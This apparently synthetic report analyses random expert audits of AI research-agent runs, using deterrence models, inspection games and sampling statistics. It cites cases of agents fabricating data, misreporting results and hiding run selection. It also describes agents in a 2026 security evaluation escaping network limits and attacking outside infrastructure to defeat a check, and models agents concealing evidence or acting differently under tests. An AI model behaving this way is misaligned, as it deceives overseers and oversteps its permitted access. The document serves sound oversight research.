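# Random audits of AI research runs under a limited budget of expert time

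## Why only a fraction of AI research runs can be checked in depth

AI agents are programs in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with software tools. They now do whole pieces of research, from designing an experiment and writing the code to running it and writing up the result. A run is one such piece of work, from the task an agent receives to its final report. In an audit, a human expert, with or without AI help, closely examines one run to see whether the method supports the conclusion. In a random audit, the run is chosen at random, with a probability the auditor knows.

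Suppose a developer's agents finish 1,000 runs in a month, and the experts able to judge them have a total of 200 hours, the verification budget. If each audit takes two hours, the experts can audit 100 runs, and nobody looks closely at the other 900. Spreading the hours evenly would give each run twelve minutes, enough to read the abstract and glance at the figures.

Two hours per audit is somewhat optimistic. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a statement of scope in several scientific fields and told them to make progress. Within a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents produced material for 45 papers and 8 experimental programmes. Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed that each item would take three working days to check, or about 160 working days in total, and they think that figure is more likely too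 low than too high. At three eight-hour days per audit, 200 hours would cover eight of the 1,000 runs. Auditing one in ten would therefore require smaller runs than these or shallower audits.

### What a run leaves behind

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a large run. They gave an agent six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, additional credit for rented processors, and web access to answer the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper. The agent reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired its own computing environment, sent drafts to AI reviewers and delivered a paper with a script to reproduce its results. The researchers who wrote the unpublished paper then graded the agent's. Each grading took days and needed experts on the exact question, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two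 papers.

Runs can be much smaller. *AppliedScientist* (2026), a system that revises a paper in response to AI reviews, needs about nine hours on one processor and $65 per paper. A thousand such runs would cost $65,000.

Each run leaves a trace consisting of its code, logs, commands, intermediate results and report. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), most research agents split the goal into sub-tasks, write and run code for each, and then turn the outputs into a narrative, often with a second agent criticising the draft. Because the report comes last, it inherits any earlier errors, and it can read just as smoothly with them as without them.

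The main example comes from an outside evaluation of The AI Scientist, an early automated research system from the company Sakana. The system tried to make neural-network training more efficient without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more arithmetic operations and took 18% more time, yet the system still claimed improved training efficiency in its report. Elsewhere, the system planned a test under several settings, dropped all but one of them in later revisions of the code, and still described the full test in the write-up. A reader could detect this second fault only by checking the code.

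In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a test set, so that no sound method could be expected to score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. In three of twenty runs, the second version of The AI Scientist reported a score of 100%, which would have looked excellent to a reader who did not know about the flipped labels. In those runs it had cut down the data it was given or made up new data, and the final papers sometimes failed to mention this.

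The same team measured how much the trace adds by asking an AI judge, a model that grades runs cheaply but with errors, to find four kinds of methodological flaw. Given only the paper, the judge flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones, barely better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it flagged 78% and 30% respectively. The judge was a small model from spring 2025, and the team had planted some of the flaws by hand, so these rates are a poor guide to how current judges would perform. The improvement from adding logs and code is more durable, because even a better judge cannot recover facts that the paper omits.

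Outside readers often lack the execution traces that a developer has when auditing its own agents. Of the 24 automated research systems examined in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), 83% released code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

Reproducing a run's results does not show that its conclusions are sound. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer re-ran five agent-written papers and got the reported numbers every time, in one case down to byte-identical files. The main faults were in interpretation. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. Another paper tested a correction on data that had little to correct, so its null result was largely predictable. An expert grader working with Kirgis and colleagues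 similarly criticized an agent for trying a few signals without success and concluding that no usable signal existed, which he called "a huge leap". To find faults like these, an expert has to work out what the experiment could have shown, and this takes most of the expert's hours.

### Why production gets cheaper and expert checking does not

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the problem with two cost curves. The cost to automate a task *i* is

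$$c_A(i)=\frac{\mathcal{H}_i}{K_C\,(A+K_{IP})}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_i$ stands for the complexity of the task, $K_C$ for computing power, $A$ for public knowledge and $K_{IP}$ for private data. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify the result is

$$c_H(i)=w(S_{nm})\cdot\frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

In this second formula, $S_{nm}$ is the checker's experience, $w$ is the wage for that experience, and $t_{fb}$ is the time until the true outcome is known. That time is milliseconds for a programming error that the compiler catches and years for an investment. The formula has no term for computing power. Experience shortens the check but raises the wage, and if the wage rises faster than the checking time falls, the most experienced checkers cost more per check.

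If, for illustration, a run costs $65 to produce and a two-hour audit at $100 an hour costs $200, the audit costs about three times as much as the run. If computing power then grows tenfold with everything else fixed, the run costs $6.50 and the audit still costs $200, about 31 times as much. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify to keep widening, partly because automation also removes the junior work through which people learn to judge such output.

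These curves are assumed, not measured. The economists chose to include computing power in one formula and not the other, so they partly assumed their conclusion. The falling curve does have some support. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability falls about five- to tenfold a year, on the benchmarks that researchers have tracked. The flat curve needs a separate argument. The waiting time in its formula doesn't quite fit research, where people pay for the labour of an audit to avoid waiting years for a failed replication.

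*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) explains why checking a paper takes so much work. A scientific argument is a network in which claims rest on evidence, evidence rests on assumptions, and some limitations affect several claims at once. A paper flattens this network into prose. The author works out the structure once, but every checker has to reconstruct it by finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and testing whether the evidence supports the claims. An agent's report poses a further difficulty because its prose may never have had such a structure behind it.

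Rasheed and colleagues report that the evaluators who caught the false efficiency claim had to spend hours working through code and logs, an effort comparable to doing the research by hand. They propose calling an agent auditable only if checking its work takes far less effort than producing it. If one measures effort in money, that standard gets harder to meet every year. At $100 an hour, $65 buys 39 minutes of an expert's time.

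AI has already reduced the expert time needed to check work in one area, mathematical proofs. When an agent writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every logical step, nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is valid. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the report claims, but that takes much less work. Experiments and data analyses cannot be checked this way, because no program can certify that a comparison was fair or a dataset suitable.

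For those, the candidates are AI judges, and the evidence on them is mixed. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that agents found every known error in their corpus before a person had looked. In one case, an agent audit found that a checking program had been accepting invalid steps, and after repairs the agents cut a claim of 269 certified results to 203. But Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite work in which nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel gave only about as much information as two independent votes. In *FARS* (2026), which reports on automated research at scale, an AI reviewer gave the system's papers a mean score of 5.0 out of 10, while human experts gave 3.2. Yet the experts scored 11% of the papers at 6 or above, against 2% for the AI reviewer, so a difference in overall severity doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

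AI help may well let an expert see more in a two-hour audit, but an expert is still needed to find out how often the judges are wrong, because the judges' own answers can't establish that. Producing more runs doesn't increase the number that experts can check. If the developer's agents finish 10,000 runs next month, experts with the same 200 hours can still audit only 100 of them. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI discovery, similarly concludes that when verifying takes far more resources than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much one can verify.

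### Estimating and deterring

The value of those 100 audits depends on their purpose. One purpose is to estimate how many runs are flawed. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend this for work that AI reviewers have accepted. They propose that experts check a random sample, publish the error rate, and repeat the process whenever the models change. Factories have long used random sampling to control quality when they cannot inspect every item.

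The other purpose is to deter flaws by making discovery likely enough that cutting corners is not worthwhile. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models this in a simple economy. Firms own agents that may chase a score instead of doing useful work, and owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes chasing the score less rewarding. The cost of verification rises with the square of its intensity. Shifting a little money from AI capacity to verification, beyond what owners choose for themselves, leaves useful output about the same and reduces the capacity that agents divert to the score. For the developer with 1,000 runs, the analogue would be to run slightly fewer and audit slightly more. This result comes from a model economy, and it assumes that agents respond to verification.

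If production grows from 1,000 runs to 10,000, a hundred random audits still estimate the flaw rate almost as well. But they lose most of their deterrent effect, because each run's chance of an audit drops from one in ten to one in a hundred.

Estimation requires nothing of the agent, but deterrence works only on a strategic agent, one whose behaviour responds to its chance of being caught and to the consequences. It may respond because training has shaped it that way or because it reasons about the matter. An agent that sincerely takes a weak experiment for a strong one will make the same mistake at any audit rate, so the auditor can count such mistakes but not deter them. The failures in the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied look like honest errors. When Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the logs, they found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the agents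 had given up their more marketable claims when the data went against them.

Other cases look less innocent. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in agent-written papers, describes an evaluation in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. This awareness doesn't prove that the agents were acting strategically, because an agent might know what it did and still disclose no more under a higher audit rate. Penalising sloppy runs in training may also make them less frequent without the agent ever having weighed a risk. Testing for deterrence therefore means checking whether behaviour changes with the chance of being caught, which a single trace cannot show.

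Choosing runs at random serves both purposes better than targeting them. A targeted audit examines a run because a score, a rule or the agent's own report marks it as suspicious. It may find more flaws per hour, but the flaw rate among suspicious runs differs from the rate among all runs, and an agent that learns what looks suspicious can avoid those signs.

### The chance that a flawed run is caught

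Five quantities describe an audit scheme. The values for catch rate and false-alarm rate below are assumptions for illustration.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Audit probability | Chance that a given run gets an audit | 0.10 |
| *h* | Audit depth | Expert hours spent on one audited run | 2 |
| *c* | Catch rate | Chance that an audit finds a serious flaw when the run has one | 0.60 |
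| *f* | False-alarm rate | Chance that an audit condemns a sound run | 0.05 |
| *q* | Detection probability | Chance that a flawed run is both audited and caught, *p* × *c* | 0.06 |

(The catch rate *c* has nothing to do with the costs $c_A$ and $c_H$ above.)

Checking a run in more depth raises the catch rate. According to *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), early checking usually finds the conspicuous errors, and going further requires independent recomputation, comparison with outside sources or a specialist's opinion, each of which takes more effort than the last. Because all audits draw on the same 200 hours, a developer who audits runs in more depth must audit a smaller fraction of them.

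Suppose 100 of the 1,000 runs have a serious flaw. A one-in-ten random audit reaches about ten of them and catches six, so the chance of catching a flawed run is *q* = 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. Four flawed runs pass their audit, and ninety are never audited. The experts also audit about 90 of the 900 sound runs and wrongly judge four or five of them to be flawed. An agent that cuts a corner goes undetected 94 times in 100, and whether the remaining risk deters it depends on how much it gains from the shortcut and how much it loses if caught.

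## Theory: how likely an audit must be to deter a strategic agent

Economists approach this question by comparing what a wrongdoer stands to gain with what it stands to lose. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) applied this comparison to offenders and the state. The state can make conviction more likely by spending more on police and courts, or it can make punishment more severe. An offender who weighs possible gains against possible losses responds to both.

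For a research agent, let *g* be the gain from a shortcut that nobody discovers, such as the reward for a positive result the agent did not earn. If an audit exposes the shortcut, the agent loses *g* and also pays a penalty *F*. Honest work counts as zero. At detection probability *q*, the shortcut is worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qF* on average, and it stops paying when

$$q \ge \frac{g}{g+F}$$

If the penalty is nine times the gain, the threshold is a 10% chance of detection. If the agent loses only the gain, *F* is zero and only certain detection deters it. The scheme of 100 two-hour audits a month detects 6% of flawed runs, so it deters the agent only if the penalty is at least 15.7 times the gain.

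If the penalty is only nine times the gain, a shortcut is still worth 0.94 − 0.54 = 0.40 of the gain, and a calculating agent takes it every time. In this model, audits below the threshold deter nobody, but real agents and tasks vary more. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a firm that scores applicants and can audit their claims. When applicants differ in what they would lose by exposure, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them, so some remaining cheating does not mean the audits have failed.

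The gain also depends on how much the honest route costs. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's running example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate assets at a cost of 0.2, with a penalty of 2 if exposed. At a 5% chance of exposure, lying costs 0.3 in total, so the applicant lies. At 40% it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at 20%. If the credential cost only 0.4, a 10% chance would be enough. A developer could lower the required chance of exposure in the same way by giving agents enough computing time to run all the planned controls, because a shortcut would then save them less.

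### False alarms

An audit that condemns sound runs punishes honest agents too. With audit probability *p* and false-alarm rate *f*, an honest agent expects to lose *pfF*, and honesty wins only if

$$p\,[\,c(g+F)-fF\,]\ge g$$

With *g* = 1, *F* = 9 and a catch rate of 0.6, the required audit probability is 16.7% if there are no false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 5% raises it to 18.0%, and a rate of 30% raises it to 30.3%.

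Suppose the AI judge that Luo and colleagues tested graded every run, so that *p* = 1. When it saw only the papers, it flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones, so the penalty would have to be about 18 times the gain to deter the agent. When it also saw the logs and code, a penalty of about half the gain would be enough. If an auditor flags sound runs as often as flawed ones, raising the penalty does not increase deterrence.

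False alarms also limit how much auditing is worth doing. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that total welfare peaks at the audit level that just deters cheating, since further audits only lead to more false accusations. They also find that an auditor that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers to deter cheating with few audits and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more audits and milder penalties.

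### When auditors choose whether to audit

The calculation so far treats the audit probability as fixed. But audits cost money, and an auditor who expects honest work has little reason to pay for them. Game theorists call this an inspection game. An audit costs the auditor *k*, and a missed flaw costs the auditor *D*. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first, then the auditor's.

| | Agent works honestly | Agent takes the shortcut |
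|---|---|---|
| **Auditor audits** | 0, −*k* | *g* − *c*(*g* + *F*), −*k* − (1 − *c*)*D* |
| **Auditor does not audit** | 0, 0 | *g*, −*D* |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent is always honest, the auditor saves money by not auditing. The agent then does better by cheating, which makes auditing worthwhile, and that makes honesty the better choice again. In equilibrium both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. The agent is indifferent when *pc*(*g* + *F*) = *g*, and the auditor is indifferent when the cheating rate times *cD* equals *k*. Hence

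$$p^*=\frac{g}{c(g+F)},\qquad \text{cheating rate}=\frac{k}{cD}$$

With *g* = 1, *F* = 9, *c* = 0.5, *k* = 1 and *D* = 40, the auditor audits 20% of runs and the agent cheats in 5% of them.

The penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Raising *F* from 9 to 19 halves auditing to 10% and leaves cheating at 5%. A harsher penalty would make the agent honest if auditing stayed at 20%, but the auditor, seeing less cheating, cuts back until cheating is worthwhile again. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument in a 1990 article, *Penalty has no impact on crime*. Reducing cheating requires changing the auditor's payoffs. For example, halving the cost of an audit halves the cheating rate to 2.5%.

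This result depends on the auditor deciding afresh each time. If the auditor instead announces an audit rate slightly above *p*\* and keeps to it, the shortcut becomes unprofitable and the agent stays honest. The four cases compare as follows for 1,000 runs.

| | Penalty *F* | Audits | Shortcuts | Total cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 9 | 200 | 50 | 2,000 |
| No commitment | 19 | 100 | 50 | 2,000 |
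| Commitment | 9 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Commitment | 19 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Without commitment, the auditor saves 100 on audits when the penalty rises but loses the same amount to additional missed flaws. With commitment, the auditor keeps the whole saving. The 200-hour budget covers only 100 two-hour audits, so the developer can run only the committed scheme with the larger penalty.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove that with many agents, larger penalties and audits that use fewer resources never leave the auditor worse off. This holds even if, after the auditor commits to a set of audit probabilities, the agents settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. The audit probability in their model varies with what an agent claims. Suppose a reported null result earns 1, a modest effect 2 and a breakthrough 4, and an audit exposes any false claim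 and deducts 10 from the agent's reward. An agent with a null result gains nothing by lying if the auditor checks modest effects 10% of the time and breakthroughs 30% of the time. The actual rates must be slightly higher, because at these rates the agent is indifferent and may choose to lie. The audits are still random, with probabilities the auditor knows, but more of the hours go to the runs that are most tempting to fake.

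Das and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by adjusting the audit rates after seeing the mix of reports. One assumption is that no single agent can shift that mix. This is doubtful when a developer's 1,000 runs all come from copies of one model, because the copies may change their behaviour together.

A commitment to audit is hard to keep because, once it deters cheating, every audit looks like a waste. To make it easier to keep, a developer can reserve the expert hours in advance and have software pick the runs at random. Honest mistakes also give the auditor a reason to continue when nobody is cheating. In the example, auditing is worthwhile whenever more than 5% of runs are flawed for any reason. If 10% contain honest mistakes, an audit uses resources worth 1 and prevents an expected loss of 2.

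### When the auditor is also a trained model

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, put two AI models into this game. A solver produces answers, and an auditor decides whether to send each answer for a fuller check. The solver gets reward $r_A$ if its answer passes or escapes audit and $r_M$ if the check finds misconduct, and it gains Ω from misbehaving in any case. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for a catch, pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit and pays a further $r_{\text{fp}}$ when it audits an honest answer. The mixed equilibrium is

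$$P(\text{honest})=\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}},\qquad P(\text{audit})=\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M}$$

The audit rate is again the solver's gain from cheating divided by its loss when caught, and how often the solver is honest depends only on the auditor's payoffs. If the auditor gains 20 from a catch, loses 1 on every audit and faces no further penalty for auditing honest answers, the solver is honest 95% of the time, as in the inspection game above. If the auditor also loses 5 for each honest answer it audits, the solver is honest only 76% of the time. A developer who penalises an AI auditor for raising needless alarms may therefore end up with more misconduct.

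Agarwal and colleagues point out that two models in training will not generally settle at this equilibrium. As the solver becomes more honest, the auditor learns to audit less, which makes misconduct worthwhile again. In one of their training runs with fixed rewards, auditing almost ceased. To prevent this, they use a controller that keeps changing the rewards as the two models learn, so that the solver stays mostly honest without constant auditing.

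They also analyse the case in which an honest attempt goes wrong with probability ε and an attempted shortcut turns out sound with the same probability. In the notation used here, the equilibrium audit rate is then Ω divided by (1 − 2ε)(*c* − *f*)($r_A$ − $r_M$). With a gain Ω of 1, a reward gap $r_A$ − $r_M$ of 10, a catch rate *c* of 0.6, a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the rate is 22.7%, compared with 16.7% without solver errors or false alarms. If the rewards for negative verdicts are large enough, a stable outcome appears in which the solver is honest and the auditor audits everything, profiting from honest mistakes and false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues consider this undesirable because full auditing is expensive.

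Their most useful proposal for a developer with few expert hours combines screening with hidden random review. The AI auditor flags suspicious answers, all of which go to a judge, who may be a human expert. Each unflagged answer also has a small chance of going to the judge, decided by a random draw after the solver and the auditor have both acted. If the review exposes an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward, so the auditor can't gain by staying silent.

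Suppose the screen flags 40 of the 100 flawed runs and 36 of the 900 sound ones. Experts audit those 76 and spend their remaining 24 audits on the 924 unflagged runs, a rate of 2.6%. With a catch rate of 0.6, they detect about 25% of flawed runs, four times as many as with purely random audits. But an agent that learns to avoid every flag faces only the random audits, so its detection probability falls to 1.6%, compared with 6% if all audits were random. How many hours to reserve for random audits depends on how well agents can learn what triggers a flag.

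### Why audits must not visibly run out

Each month has a limited number of audits, and an agent that can see how many are left may wait until there are none. Melvin Dresher modelled this as a game between an inspector and an inspectee, typically applied to arms control. The inspector has fewer inspections than there are time periods. The inspectee can count the inspections and violates at most once. An inspection in the same period as the violation always catches it and ends the game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the model to repeated violations.

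Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspectee earns 1 from an undetected violation, −1 from a detected one and 0 from complying. If the inspector always inspected in the same period, the inspectee would violate in the other. The inspector therefore inspects in the first period with probability *p*. Violating in the first period then earns the inspectee 1 − 2*p* on average. Waiting earns *p* on average, because the inspectee can violate safely in the second period if the inspector has already used the inspection, and must comply otherwise. The two payoffs are equal at *p* = 1/3.

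With three periods, the inspector should inspect in the first, second and third with overall probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The last period gets the most weight because an unused inspection continues to deter until the end, and using it early leaves every later period unprotected.

Von Stengel then lets the inspector commit to these probabilities with something like a public roulette wheel. The inspectee now obeys the rules until the inspections run out, then violates them as often as it can. Commitment still cuts the inspector's expected loss from 2/3 to 1/3 in the two-period case if the inspector also loses 0.5 from a detected violation.

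The developer faces the same danger. Auditing 20% of runs as they arrive would deter agents from cutting corners if the penalty were nine times the gain, but the 100 audits would run out around run 500, halfway through the month. Agents that could see this would then cut corners for the rest of the month.

A research run leaves a trace, so experts can audit it after it ends. The developer can wait until all 1,000 runs have finished and then draw 100 of them. Every run is then still open to audit when the agent acts. The drawback is delay, since people may want to use the results sooner. If audits must happen during the month, an independent lottery for each run keeps the chance of an audit constant, but the number of audits varies. At a 10% rate it averages 100 with a standard deviation of 9.5, so a developer would need to reserve about 240 hours to be reasonably sure of completing every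 audit drawn.

### Repeated misconduct and single acts

In von Stengel's model, the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends, provided the penalty for each is proportional to its reward. This is convenient because an auditor rarely knows that number, but the chance of exposure still depends heavily on it.

If the penalty is 18 times the gain, the threshold is 1/19, or 5.3%. If audits just meet that threshold, an agent that cuts corners in 50 runs has about a 93% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.947^50). An agent that cheats only once, in the run that matters most, has only a 5.3% chance of being caught.

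The 93% figure holds only if each audit has an independent chance of finding the flaw. Suppose the 5.3% comes from auditing one run in ten with a catch rate of 0.53, and that this catch rate means experts recognise 53% of the kinds of shortcut and always miss the rest. An agent that uses the same kind in all 50 runs will almost certainly have at least one of them audited, but its chance of being caught is only about 53%. Varying the experts and their methods would raise that chance back towards 93%.

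Discovering one shortcut also gives the developer a reason to reopen the model's other traces. If the agent then loses everything it gained from *n* shortcuts, its expected gain is *n* × 0.947^*n* times the gain from one, which peaks at 18 or 19 shortcuts. Reopening old traces therefore gives the agent a reason not to take a fiftieth shortcut, even without any further penalty, but it doesn't deter the first.

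A single act can also have much higher stakes. Von Stengel gives the example of repeated thefts of nuclear material, where the theft that completes a bomb is the most valuable. The research equivalent might be a faked safety test that leads a developer to release a dangerous system. The gain may be so large that no penalty could be 18 times greater, and the harm may come before the audit. Auditing every such run would still catch only 53% of the fakes. Random audits therefore work much better against repeated corner-cutting than against one decisive deception.

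### When the agent can hide the evidence

So far this report has treated the catch rate as fixed, but an agent that expects an audit can tamper with its trace. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) give three conditions for rare audits to still work: the evidence must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must be unable to learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward.

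Suppose an agent spends *e* on hiding a shortcut, which reduces the catch rate to *c*(*e*). Let *S* be everything the agent loses on exposure, *g* + *F* in the earlier notation. Deterrence then requires

$$p\ge\frac{1}{S}\,\max_{e}\frac{g-e}{c(e)}$$

The fraction is the agent's net gain divided by the remaining chance that an audit catches it, and the auditor must plan for the hiding method that makes this fraction largest. With a gain of *g* = 1, a penalty of *S* = 10 and an undisguised catch rate of 0.5, the required audit rate is 20%. If the agent can doctor its logs, reducing its net gain to 0.6 and the catch rate to 0.1, the fraction rises from 2 to 6 and the required audit rate to 60%. A penalty ten times as large would lower that rate to 6%. But if the agent can erase the evidence completely and still have a net gain, the fraction is infinite, and no audit rate or penalty deters it.

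More auditing can also make cheating harder to see. In this example, the agent gains from doctoring the logs only when the audit rate is above 10%. It is caught 5% of the time at an audit rate of 10%, when it leaves the logs alone, and 1.5% of the time at 15%, when it doctors them. It cheats as often as before, but an auditor who counted only the catches would conclude that cheating had fallen by more than two-thirds.

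Secrecy about which runs will be audited matters most when audits are rare. Suppose undetected cheating raises an agent's payoff by 1, and finding out beforehand whether a run will be audited lowers it by 0.3. If the agent finds out and cheats only when there will be no audit, its expected gain from cheating is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of an audit. The scheme deters it only if that gain is no more than 0.3, which means auditing at least 70% of runs. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent never risks it. Gans and Holden prove a general form of this result. Choosing which runs to audit after they have finished removes the problem, since there is nothing to find out beforehand.

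Gans and Holden apply their conditions to an incident of July 2026, in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit an answer string as proof. Many had already obtained the strings by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on how they had done so and kept attacking other systems to find ways of defeating it. OpenAI's grader did not check this. The worst outcome the agents anticipated was disqualification, which would at most deprive them of credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed among themselves had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so stopping honestly would have earned no credit, and an unauthorised attempt could not leave them worse off. The evidence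 of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden blame the size of the penalty and the use of a grader fixed in advance, both of which OpenAI controlled.

When penalties can't be made larger, Gans and Holden suggest lowering the gain from cheating, for instance by giving credit for stopping. Under the developer's 6% scheme, with a penalty of nine, a shortcut was worth 40% of the gain. If an honest report of failure received 40% of the credit for a success, the agent would no longer gain by taking the shortcut. With no penalty, honest failure would have to receive 94%. However, an agent may then report failure without trying. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build their theory on the premise that an AI can pretend to be less capable than it is but can't fake a capability it lacks. A developer can therefore check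 a claimed success more easily than a claimed inability.

### What could count as a penalty for an AI

Each of these formulas needs a value for *F*, measured in something that affects the agent's behaviour. People's wealth limits how large a fine they can pay. Gans and Holden argue that an AI developer escapes this limit because it writes the training objective and can set penalties at any scale, but they add that a nominal penalty need not change how an AI ranks its actions. Bergemann and colleagues also start from agents whose preferences are unknown. A developer could plausibly try three penalties.

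**Lower reward in training.** This penalty most clearly affects behaviour, because training changes the model whether or not it thinks about penalties. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" in this sense, to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. Audit verdicts have to feed into training for this to work, and there are few of them. In the running example, a month of audits yields six correct penalties and four or five false ones. A flawed run is still twelve times as likely as a sound one to draw a penalty, so the training signal is weak but in the right direction.

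Training methods can also cancel the effect of a penalty's size. Agarwal and colleagues use one in which the model attempts each task eight times and each attempt's reward is normalised against the others. In its standard form, the method subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven honest attempts earn 0 and one undetected shortcut earns 1. The shortcut's normalised score is +2.65. If an audit exposes the shortcut, its score is −2.65, whether the penalty reduces its reward to −9 or to −9,000. In this case training favours the shortcut unless auditors detect it at least half the time, however large the penalty. A developer who wants severe penalties to make up for rare audits would have to drop or change the normalisation.

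Lower reward also penalises only the shortcuts that auditors find, so it may teach an agent to hide its shortcuts. After training has ended, a bad verdict can change a later version of the model, but not the one that did the work unless the developer trains it again.

**Rejected work.** Rejecting a flawed result removes the gain but adds no penalty, so *F* = 0 and only certain detection would deter the agent. The developer can add a penalty by also voiding other results when it finds a shortcut. If it voids 19 other runs worth as much as the faked one, the threshold falls to 5%. But the four or five false alarms a month would then void about 85 further runs, most of them sound. Rejection also deters only an agent that cares whether people accept its work. Training for successful results may produce something like that concern, but a developer can't assume it will.

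**Withdrawal from use.** *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models an AI that its developer cannot punish, only test and then decide whether to deploy. A misaligned AI earns *R* if it is deployed and acts badly, −1 if it is deployed and acts well, and 0 if it is never deployed. If it can tell tests from real tasks, it acts well in every test and badly once deployed, so the tests are worthless. If it can't tell them apart, it must behave the same way in both. It is willing to act well with a probability of up to *R*/(*R* + 1), because above that its expected payoff from deployment is negative. For *R* = 3 that limit is 75%. If an AI would rather be deployed and act well than not be deployed at all, testing can make it act well all the time.

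The threat therefore works only on an AI that values being in use and cannot tell tests from real tasks. To get the most discipline out of the tests, the developer also has to commit to a deployment rule in advance, although it can screen out misaligned systems without that commitment. The same conditions apply to audits followed by withdrawal. An agent that cares only about finishing its current run loses nothing when the developer later retires the model. A developer that depends on the model may also hesitate to retire it over one faked experiment, and an agent that can reason about the developer's interests could foresee this.

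## Theory: what a random sample of audits shows about the runs nobody checked

A hundred audits a month may be too few to deter an agent, but they can still measure how often its runs are flawed. Say the experts audit 100 of the 1,000 runs and find 10 flawed. From those verdicts alone, the total number of flawed runs could be anywhere from 10, if the other 900 are all sound, to 910, if they are all flawed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out this kind of range for models whose answers people have only partly checked. Choosing the audited runs at random narrows the range, because a large random sample seldom differs much from the runs it leaves out.

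### What a clean result proves

Let *r* be the flaw rate, the share of all runs with a serious flaw. One audit finds a flaw with probability *rc*, so the chance that *n* audits find at least one is

$$1-(1-rc)^n$$

With a flaw rate of 10%, a catch rate of 0.6 and 100 audits, the chance of catching at least one flawed run is 99.8%. In a batch of fixed size, if *p* is the share of runs audited and *c* is the catch rate, each flawed run has a chance *pc* of detection. The probability that all *D* flawed runs go undetected is therefore about (1 − *pc*)^*D*. The table applies this formula to 100 audits of 1,000 runs.

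| Flawed runs in 1,000 | Chance of finding none, catch rate 1 | Chance of finding none, catch rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 16% |
| 10 | 35% | 54% |
| 1 | 90% | 94% |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence against 100 flawed runs and almost no evidence against one. By convention, statisticians rule out any flaw rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. If audits miss nothing, the borderline rate solves (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = −2.996, and for small *r* the logarithm is close to −*r*, so

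$$r\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 100 audits find no flaws, the rule of three puts the flaw rate below 3%, or 30 runs in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from a new operation, and advised using it when there are more than 30 patients.

Real audits miss some flaws. Replacing *r* with *rc* in the derivation gives

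$$r\approx\frac{3}{nc}$$

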